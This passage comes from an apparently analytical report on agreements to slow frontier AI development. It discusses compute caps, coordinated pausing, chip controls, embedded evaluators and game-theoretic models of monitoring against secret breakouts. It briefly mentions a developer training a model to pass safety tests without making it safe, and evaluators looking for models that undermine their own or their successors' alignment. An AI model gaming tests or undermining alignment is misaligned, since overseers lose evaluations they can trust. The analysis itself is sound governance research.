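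None of these figures covers unreleased models, which matter most to an agreement about development. Both American and Chinese labs may have reached the scores earlier in private. Three months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lead in released models but a weak estimate of the real lead.

If the real lead is three months, American companies could halt only until Chinese developers caught up. In Gan's model, that would take three months, the same as the lead, if Chinese developers have been keeping pace entirely through their own research. It would take nine months, three times the lead, if about 94% of their progress comes from diffusion. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A rival three months behind would get there first unless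 the cap also delayed that rival by at least nine months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than any estimate of the lead, and so probably requires China's participation. If negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would favor developing AI as slowly as possible without losing to China.

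Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring the American lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which increasingly turns into speed as AI takes over more of the research. On this view, the US can accept losing some of its lead in models because it can move faster later. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the US could not. If five American companies split the US computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single pooled Chinese project.

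Parrack's argument is also relevant to what China would gain from a deal. A follower that expects to fall further behind if both sides develop at full speed would benefit from a mutual freeze, even if it stayed in second place, whereas the leader would give up a growing advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that this benefit is enough and expects China to refuse any deal that makes second place permanent.

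### Paying outsiders to join

In the five-developer example, the outsider to a four-member agreement gets 4 and would get 2 by joining. To bring it in, the members have to close that gap of 2 by making joining better, making staying out worse, or both.

The fifth developer's restraint is worth 1 to each of the other four, so each could pay it 0.5 and still be better off by 0.5. But the developer they pay ends up with 4 and each of the others with 1.5, so every developer would rather be the one that held out. The parties to the Montreal Protocol partly avoided this problem. They created a fund in 1990 to cover developing countries' extra costs, and a rich country could not claim the money by threatening to leave. AI developers have no equally clear way to tell who deserves payment.

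Members can also offer outsiders access to their technology. Sharing capabilities spreads them, and an outsider that joins, learns and leaves keeps what it has learned. Access to rented computing power is easier to withdraw. In one scenario in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, Chinese companies rent American computing power through the large American cloud providers, which could in principle cut them off. But Rhodium estimates that in this scenario the American advantage in computing power would shrink from a peak of seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030.

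Members may, however, benefit from giving away their safety research. Gan models a case in which the leader takes its longest pause and both countries then continue to the end of the race. The chance of catastrophe in that case falls from 94% to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. But as Stafford and colleagues warn, safety work that only makes recklessness less dangerous can encourage it.

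### What the Montreal Protocol did to countries that stayed out

The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Article 4 required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members later stopped exporting the chemicals to non-members and banned imports of some products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty could still produce the chemicals, but it could not sell them to members, so its export market shrank each time another country joined. Producers also could not profitably move to a non-member country to supply members' markets. Members could exempt a non-member that showed it complied with the limits, so the penalty depended more on a country's conduct than on whether it had signed.

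The same kind of penalty changes the five-developer example. Suppose each member's ban lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.6 and doesn't affect the member's own. If there are three members, another developer gets 3 − 1.8 = 1.2 outside and would get 1 by joining, so it stays out. If there are four, it gets 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 outside and would get 2 by joining, so it joins. A participation threshold of four can therefore bring in the first four developers, and the ban brings in the fifth. The ban also keeps all five in, since a member that left would drop from 2 to 1.6. In reality members lose trade too, and the ban is credible only if they would rather bear that loss than let the outsider profit.

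### Chips as the equivalent for AI

Nothing in force for AI works this way, but American restrictions on chips come closest, because advanced AI depends on hardware that few companies can make. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. According to Rhodium Group, the US Commerce Department has since issued a rule against Chinese developers renting American computing power in overseas data centres.

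These controls apply whether or not China restrains itself. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining, but Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. The controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to join. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by the state-run Global Times, Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called Amodei's position contradictory. Salib's proposal is closer to the Montreal model because the US would threaten to throttle trade to get China into a mutual deal. That threat works only if China believes the restrictions would ease once it complied.

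Chip controls gain less time than their supporters might expect. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would double the American advantage in computing power in 2027, from six times to 12 times. In Gan's model, halving a country's computing power cuts its research speed by about 29%, because speed only doubles when computing power quadruples. The closest case Gan models, a 25% cut in the follower's own research speed, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better security against theft and distillation may help more than further limits on chips. Anthropic is much more optimistic in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, and thinks that action against both chip evasion and distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months.

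Controls also provoke a response. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in written testimony that Chinese companies have turned to more efficient algorithms to make up for scarce computing power, and that China is trying to make nearly every part of the chip supply chain itself. Rhodium's estimate for 2030 under strict enforcement is 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly and five times if it grows quickly, in which case a member's threat to withhold chips would lose most of its force.

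The direct equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's import bans would be a ban on outsiders' AI products in members' markets. This could work against a company that sells a hosted service, but it would work badly against free models that anyone can download, which are Chinese developers' most competitive products.

### Letting members speed up when an outsider gets close

If penalties and payments fail, the agreement can still protect its members by relaxing their limits as an outsider approaches their level. A company is more likely to sign if it knows the limits will not hold it back while a rival overtakes it. An outsider that benefits from the members' restraint also has a reason to stay below the point at which the limits relax, or to hide its progress.

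The level at which the clause releases members has to leave them time to react. With a 12-month catch-up time, members that want six months in reserve can halt for only six. By then, in the simple example, the follower has closed almost 70% of the gap, because diffusion makes the early progress fast. A clause that released members once half the gap had closed would end the halt after about four months, when the outsider still needed eight more to catch up. It would be better to base the clause on an estimate of the remaining catch-up time that accounts for the outsider's computing power and how much of its progress it makes alone.

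The members also have to agree in advance on who makes that estimate and which tests to use. One side can cite a gap of 3% and another three months, and both can be right. If the agreement leaves the choice open, a member that wants to race again will pick whichever measure makes the outsider look closest.

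## Choosing what is restricted, when it starts and when it ends

A developer trying to get around an agreement will look for useful work that the limits do not cover. The agreement should therefore restrict the activity that creates the danger, but the other members must also be able to see whether anyone is doing it. A rough comparison of five possible restrictions shows that these aims often conflict.

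| Restriction on | How well it tracks danger | How easily others can check it | Where effort can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a model | Fairly well at first, worse each year | Fairly easily, because large runs need thousands of specialised chips | Better algorithms and data, or more computation when the model runs |
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Well, if total computing power is stable | With difficulty, because capability work can pass as safety work | More chips, or research under another label |
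| Use of AI to do AI research | Well, if AI drives most progress | With difficulty, because outsiders must know which model the researchers use | Older models and human researchers |
| Internal use of new models | Well, for dangers that arise before release | With great difficulty | Training models to use later |
| Release of new models | Well for misuse by the public, badly for secret progress | Very easily | Internal development |

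A limit on release is the simplest to check, and Alaga and Schuett think most dangerous scenarios can happen only if a developer releases its model. But a model can also do harm if staff use it internally or somebody steals it. If research continues during the restriction, capability may jump when the restriction ends.

Internal use is much harder to police. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft treaty, notes that inspectors can more easily tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. It therefore aims to stop training before models capable of such work exist. This approach assumes that existing models cannot advance AI research much by themselves. They did not clearly seem able to when the draft appeared, but the assumption weakens as AI takes over more of the research.

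*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compared several of these restrictions for a single lab. The scenario again assumes an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. One rule sets minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which leaves 7.7% for capability research instead of the usual 50%. Another requires capability researchers to use an AI model from 21 months earlier. Each rule delays development by up to a year.

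If safety research achieves nothing, both rules raise the chance of catastrophe, because the lab spends longer operating dangerous models. The minimum shares raise it by 5.4 percentage points and the old-model rule by 16.8. The old-model rule does worse because it slows the lab most near the end, when its models are most dangerous. Gan also tried ten sets of assumptions about safety research and retuned the rules for each. The minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points, while the effect of the old-model rule ranged from a 36-point fall to a 12-point rise.

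That favours limiting the share of computing power, but a fixed share becomes less restrictive as a company buys more chips. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after about 16 months 7.7% of it will equal 50% of the original amount. An agreement that limits the share therefore also needs to limit the total.

### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

The 2025 draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Developers must report runs above 10²² operations and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors before starting. A separate cap of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. Without this second cap, developers could keep improving the 50 to 100 models that had already exceeded the main cap by mid-2025.

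These limits apply to a proxy for capabilities. Limiting capabilities directly would be preferable, according to the draft, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The proxy also becomes less accurate as algorithms improve. At the threefold annual efficiency gain mentioned earlier, a fixed cap quickly becomes less restrictive.

| Years after the cap takes effect | Operations originally needed to match a model trained at the cap | Cap that would keep capability constant |
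|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ |

After a little over four years, a run of 10²² operations could produce a model as capable as one that originally needed 10²⁴, the main cap. Such a run takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft lets anyone operate without monitoring. A developer could then reach that capability without using a monitored data centre.

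Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and a similar invention could undermine a cap before the members had time to meet.

To address this, the draft also restricts research. It bans or controls work that would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, and it allows only approved methods in training runs above 10²² operations. The head of the treaty's technical body can also change the caps immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after 30 days unless it is approved by the governing council, where the United States and China each have a veto. A company agreement could copy this emergency power, but the research restrictions would be harder to copy because pursuing a promising idea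 may take only a few people and ordinary computers.

### Using danger as the trigger

The 2025 draft would apply its limits from the start because nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. An agreement that instead waits for evidence of danger is easier to sign, since developers who think the danger is remote expect to give up little.

Most triggers of this kind derive from if-then commitments, an idea that Holden Karnofsky helped develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under such a commitment, if a model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer must delay deployment or development until specified protections are in place.

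Karnofsky's main example is a model that can advise a malicious person on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%.

Nobody can safely run that experiment, so testers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them probably cannot do the harder job, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections apply once tests show the capability is near. A wide buffer makes false alarms more likely, and in a joint agreement a false alarm stops every member.

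By 2024 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published detailed policies like this, and 16 companies had said they would adopt something similar. Some policies were more binding than others. OpenAI's tied particular levels of capability to a halt in deployment or development, while Google DeepMind's let the company choose protections case by case.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause when it rewrote its policy, as described earlier. Karnofsky had anticipated that rivals might not hold back and suggested an escape clause that would release a developer if someone without such a commitment was close to building a more capable model. But with the best open-weight model about three months behind, a developer could argue that a rival is always close. The clause therefore needs to state how closeness is measured, for example by how long the rival would still need to catch up.

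### Coordinated pausing

The joint scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, outlined earlier, has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to those already in use and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
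4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds protections. The others take similar precautions where appropriate.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety standard, which may need to be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

A developer cannot restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so members would have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models. The scheme also does not define what makes two models similar. A rival that wants to continue will point to differences in design or training data, so an agreement should define similarity before any model fails.

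Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody formally, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, with penalties under a contract | The developers together |
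| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

They eventually want a legal requirement, but consider a mutual auditor the best compromise between what would help and what is feasible. A mutual auditor also helps when an agreement has no outside enforcer, because all the members receive the same result from the same source and are less likely to disagree about whether the pause has begun. It may also ease the antitrust problem, since the developers don't need to notify each other directly.

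The trigger gives developers new ways to cheat. A leader could trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a laggard could trigger one to catch up. A developer could also train a model to pass the tests without making it safe. Alaga and Schuett suggest keeping some test material secret and protecting whistleblowers, but these measures make it harder for members to check the auditor's work.

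The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic described earlier followed security incidents, so they are not examples of a shared capability test in use. But they suggest that serious incidents should also trigger an agreement's restrictions, because a dangerous event may happen before a model fails a test.

The results of testing a model's protections can also depend on how hard the testers try. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a test in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A clause that requires only that a model pass a safety test therefore leaves out important details, such as how long the testers have and who may take part.

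### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Uncertainty about the danger can also change the game the members are playing. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). In experiments of this type, each player decides how much of a personal fund to spend on cutting emissions. If the group spends too little in total, it crosses a danger threshold and everyone suffers a heavy loss.

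When players knew where the threshold was, they were almost certain to cooperate to avoid it, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. Uncertainty about its location brought back the prisoner's dilemma. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that in experiments of this kind, coordination collapsed and catastrophe was almost guaranteed. Groups with an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups with no threshold.

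The five-developer example shows why the location matters. In the all-or-nothing version, safety is worth 5 to everyone. If the developers do not know how many must hold back to prevent a disaster, and every number from one to five is equally likely, each additional developer that restrains itself raises the chance of safety by a fifth, which is worth 1 to everyone. These are the payoffs in the original table, so uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though safety is still worth 5.

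A small amount of uncertainty need not do this. If the other four developers hold back, the fifth loses 3 by also holding back and gains 5 if its own restraint turns out to be decisive. It should therefore hold back if it is more than 60% sure that four are not enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, found that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around a similar dividing line. Theory had predicted that groups would succeed when uncertainty was below the line and fail when it was above.

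These experiments do not show that AI developers would cooperate if they agreed on a precise cap. A limit of 10²⁴ operations defines a breach, but it doesn't establish that disaster begins there. A developer that thinks the danger starts at 10²⁶ has little to fear from a run slightly above the cap, apart from the other members' response. Developers also do not know how likely each possible disaster threshold is, and this kind of uncertainty was particularly damaging to cooperation in laboratory games.

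The analogy is also imperfect because the climate games depend on a group total, so one player can make up for another's shortfall. Developers cannot compensate for each other in this way if one reckless company is enough to cause a disaster. If they all believe this, they at least know that everyone must take part, even if they don't know which capability is dangerous. Better tests could reduce that uncertainty, and even a modest improvement could matter a great deal if the developers are close to the dividing line.

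### How the restriction ends

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* distinguishes relaxing an agreement, for example by raising a compute cap, from ending it. None of the treaties it surveyed sets criteria for declaring that the treaty has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover members that want to leave early. An AI agreement needs such criteria, because a permanent restriction would give up the benefits of safe AI.

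A fixed end date is easy to verify, and it has plenty of precedent, including the START nuclear weapons treaty, which had a 15-year term. But the date will arrive whether or not AI has become safe to develop, and companies can spend the last months preparing to speed up development as soon as the restriction ends. A fixed end date also creates a known last round, with the problems described earlier.

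A safety condition follows the danger more closely but is harder to write. The members could require a capable model whose outputs researchers can fully explain, or one that withstands a specified number of hours of attack. They could also ask a council of experts whether development is safe, though they might disagree with its answer. A period without AI accidents would be easier to measure, but someone who wanted to prolong the restriction could cause one. A good record under the restriction would also be weak evidence that AI would stay safe without it.

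The paper recommends combining a date with a safety condition. The restriction would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

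Five years is a long time to leave the paper's assumed compute cap unchanged. If algorithms kept improving at the rate in the 2025 draft, a developer at the cap could by then train a model that would originally have needed 243 times as many operations. A departing member could also gain a lead during the four-month notice period, unless it must keep to the limits until that period ends.

Relaxing the limits in stages avoids a sudden return to full speed and gives the members time to test new models at each step. The steps have to allow for progress in algorithms and for idle computing power. If the members raised a compute cap tenfold after two years, a developer could train a model that would have needed 90 times the original cap when it was set. Under Gan's assumptions, a lab that pauses for a year comes back with four times as much computing power.

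Who decides when the restriction ends also affects the result. Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to resume before the one whose model failed. A company that is behind can keep the leaders waiting if the decision must be unanimous, and the most impatient company restarts the race if each decides for itself. Letting an auditor decide avoids both problems, but the auditor needs discretion because no test can settle every case. The members should therefore make it hard for any one company to dismiss the auditor.

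### Limiting danger and delay together

Members may want to promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling and that the delay will not last too long, but Gan shows that they may be unable to keep both promises. In the scenario, a risk ceiling limits the combined chance of catastrophe from three companies to about 4.8% a month. A deadline allows each advance in capability to arrive at most 12 months late, which gives the lab at most 30 months for the takeoff.

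Without any new safety knowledge, operating the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If the lab devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months at the assumed rate of progress, and all of them would take 17.2 months. At 57% of that rate, the work would take the full 30 months. If safety research is any less productive, the lab cannot keep both promises under any plan.

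Even 57% is optimistic, because it leaves no computing power for developing the model. In Gan's workable plan, the lab spends the first year entirely on safety research. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the lab can then follow its original development schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50%, and put the rest into safety. The lab can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, but customers get no service until the takeoff ends after 30 months.

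Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so the members must decide whether the delay or the danger should grow if it is less productive than assumed. With a ceiling on danger, the delay grows. In Gan's simulations, keeping to the ceiling takes 25 months of delay if research is half as productive as assumed and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. With a fixed date or fixed shares of computing power, the delay stays the same but the danger grows.

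A monthly ceiling can also permit a large total risk. Gan calculates that a lab could stay within this one for 30 months and still have a 77% chance of catastrophe. Members that choose a ceiling should also limit the total risk. They still need an assessor whose estimates they will accept.

### A sample clause

The following clause is for the five equal developers. Its numbers are illustrative, and an annex would list the tests and define capability research. If safety work takes longer than expected, the restriction continues by default, but a large majority can end it.

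> During a restriction, no member may exceed the annex's limits on computing power for any training run or for capability research as a whole. Every six months, the assessor lowers both limits to offset measured progress in algorithms. A restriction begins for all members 48 hours after the assessor reports that any member's model has failed a listed test or caused a listed type of incident. For each test, the annex states the result that counts as a failure and the minimum hours of expert effort. The members jointly appoint one assessor, whom they may dismiss only by a vote of at least four. Any member may request one repeat test by a second assessor, who must report within 14 days and whose result is final. The restriction stays in force until the second assessor reports. Once the members' models pass a wider set of tests than the one that began the restriction, the assessor relaxes the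 limits in three steps at least two months apart. After 12 months, and every six months after that, the members vote on the restriction, which continues unless at least four vote to end it. If the assessor finds that an outsider is less than six months from overtaking the members, the limits rise for all of them by the amount needed to prevent this.

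## Checking compliance and paying for it

The sample clause relies on an assessor who can see what the developers are doing and report it in time. Gan cites an American government assessment of START nuclear treaty verification that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready soon enough to help. An AI agreement needs all three. If inspectors find a secret training run only after the cheater has taken a decisive lead, the discovery comes too late to deter anyone.

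### What outsiders can observe

| Source of information | Who sees it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared computing power | Inspectors who count chips and visit data centres | The most a developer could do | Undeclared chips, and the purpose of the declared ones |
| Training records | Auditors with access to the developer's logs | Which runs took place and how large they were | Runs elsewhere, and capability work under another name |
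| Reports from the chips | Anyone who trusts the chips' design | Whether a chip did only permitted work | Chips that lack the mechanism or that someone has altered |
| Embedded evaluators | Assessors inside the company | Internal models, plans and practices | Projects that the company keeps from them |

Counting chips is the simplest check, because chips are physical objects made in few factories. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last of three reports on building checks into AI hardware, proposes an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, so that inspectors would not depend on a developer's count. But a count does not show what the chips are doing. Plan A, the proposed pause between the United States and China, would therefore allow training runs only in data centres that inspectors audit. A large run anywhere else would be a breach, whatever its purpose.

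An audited data centre has to keep records that show what kind of work used its chips. Suppose an agreement limits capability research to 10% of a company's computing power, and the company secretly uses another 5% for it but records that work as safety research. In Gan's model, research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so the hidden work makes capability research about 22% faster. If the limit were 1%, the same hidden 5% would make it almost two and a half times as fast. A stricter limit therefore needs more accurate records.

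Chips could provide some of those records. In Aarne and Petrie's proposal, each AI chip carries a second processor that can produce verifiable claims about what the chip has done or will do. In principle, a company could use these to prove, without handing over its code, that a run had stayed within the limit. Rivals would first have to trust the processor's design, and Aarne and Petrie doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough. They suggest that rival blocs either design the processor together or each supply one, with the chip shutting down if the two processors disagree.

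They would also test a random sample of finished chips, for example one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. For 100 altered chips, the chance is under 10%. Sampling therefore suits limits on large training runs, because a cheater would need many altered chips to evade them. It gives little protection against model theft, for which one altered chip may be enough. Chips already in use lack the second processor, so an agreement that starts soon would have to rely mainly on people.

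### What evaluators have been able to see

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss dangers from a company's internal use of its models and from weak internal controls. These tests would also miss a developer that secretly exceeded the agreed limits while appearing to keep to them.

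METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already gone further. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR staff access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In September, Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step in a plan for pacing AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to host them at OpenAI too. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommends that the assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

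Of the two companies, Anthropic has since given METR the broader access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to leave out confidential information.

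METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret it.

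A company and its evaluators may also disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. If the same threshold had been the trigger for a joint restriction, whether five companies had to stop could have depended on whose judgment counted.

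OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published by OpenAI in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. Their work concerns alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people study training, testing and internal use under defined rules of access. They look for signs that models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits of its work.

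Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter terms. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December and covers a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can see the models' raw reasoning, selected alignment tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI can refuse. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

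Transluce itself says the pilot's access is not comparable to employee-level access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met its commitments under the White House accord, but not Altman's stronger pledge. A ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious weakness for an agreement on pace, because a cheater would use those models.

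An agreement would also need evaluators to check whether each developer is keeping to the agreed limit, because rivals need to know this when deciding whether to hold back. Current assessments focus on the risks that models pose. METR's study of research acceleration at Anthropic comes closest to measuring pace, but it doesn't check compliance with a limit. An evaluator inside one company also can't rule out a secret project in a data centre that the company rents elsewhere. Embedded evaluators and chip counts therefore work best together, because evaluators can use the count to establish how much computing power they have to account for.

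### What openness costs

Evidence of compliance can also help a rival. A rival that checks the size of a training run from a detailed log may also learn how the company made the run efficient. Coe and Vaynman (2020) use this problem to explain why arms control between states is rare. As Gan summarises their argument, the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can threaten a state's security. Anthropic's redactions suggest that companies face a commercial version of the same problem.

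A developer can limit what rivals learn by letting an assessor see everything and report only whether the developer is complying. Rivals then have to trust the assessor, and the assessor becomes an attractive target for thieves, especially if it works inside several competing companies, as METR does. METR (2026) describes two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information in either case, but considered both near-misses.

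Information about capability can also change how hard rivals race. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know one another's capabilities, at least if the teams are hostile enough. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that this effect depends on how decisive a small lead is. In its model, unlike the earlier one, luck also affects who wins, and a decisiveness parameter sets how much a lead improves a team's odds.

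If capabilities are then revealed, rivals that discover they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, while rivals that discover they are close cut more corners. In one of the paper's examples, with strong hostility between teams, openness makes the race more dangerous if decisiveness, or how much a lead counts toward winning, is above about 6, and safer if it is below that. At a decisiveness of 6, a lead of 0.1, on a scale where capability ranges from 0 to 1.44, gives a team about a 65% chance of winning.

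Emery and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive if progress comes mainly from using more computing power with known methods, and less decisive if researchers must search among many possible approaches. Leading American developers are nearly level, so publishing their exact capabilities could intensify their race if computing power remains the main source of progress. The same information might make a race less intense if one side was clearly behind. Their model doesn't include an agreement, so it cannot show how rivals would react if each also knew that the others were keeping to a limit.

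### How much checking deters a breakout

More checking costs more, so the parties need to know how much is enough. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan answers this with a game between a leading country and a follower. Each country either pauses or secretly advances, and without any checks the payoffs are:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
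| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The payoffs assume that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and that the countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Racing is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, and waiting while the rival advances is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

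The leader first proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, the average number of findings a month that inspectors would make about a secret programme. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, each country pays 27*m* in advance and then decides whether to pause or cheat. If one cheats, the other has a response window of *w* months in which a finding is still useful. If a finding arrives within the window, the other country restarts its own programme, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheater then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

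A cheater escapes detection throughout the window with probability e^(−*mw*). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × e^(−*mw*).

This simplifies to e^(−*mw*) ≤ 1.5/2.2. Taking logarithms gives *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters cheating is

*m* = 0.383/*w*.

With a window of 12 months, that is about 0.032 findings a month. Inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, and would have only a 32% chance of finding it in time. Such weak monitoring is enough because a cheater risks falling from 2.5 to 1.0 for a gain of 0.7.

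With a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. The monitoring works by deterrence, so it could fail badly if a government valued victory more than its rivals believed. To keep the chance of a successful breakout below 10%, inspectors would have to make about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate that gives a 32% chance of detection.

The parties would not pay for that. Cooperation is worth 2.5 and racing 1.0, so neither country will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring. At a price of 27 for each monthly finding, they can afford 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring that deters cheating costs no more than this, which requires

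0.383/*w* ≤ 0.056, or *w* ≥ 6.9 months.

Gan calls 6.9 months the critical window. If the countries have less time than that to respond, they could still deter a breakout, but at least one of them would rather race than pay for the monitoring required. Even with a longer window, it is still an equilibrium for both countries to race, so affordable monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

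Gan's price covers only resources. Suppose each country also loses secrets worth 0.5 by opening its records, whether or not anyone cheats. It then has only 1.0 left for monitoring, and the critical window rises to 10.3 months. The agreement could still begin with a 12-month window, but it would last less than six months, because the window shrinks as the pause goes on.

### Why the window shrinks

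During a pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep buying chips. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause is as far behind as it was when the pause began, but it can do its own research twice as fast. It therefore needs less time to catch up, which leaves the leader less time to respond.

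| Months since the pause began | Response window in months | Findings needed a month | What cooperation is worth after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
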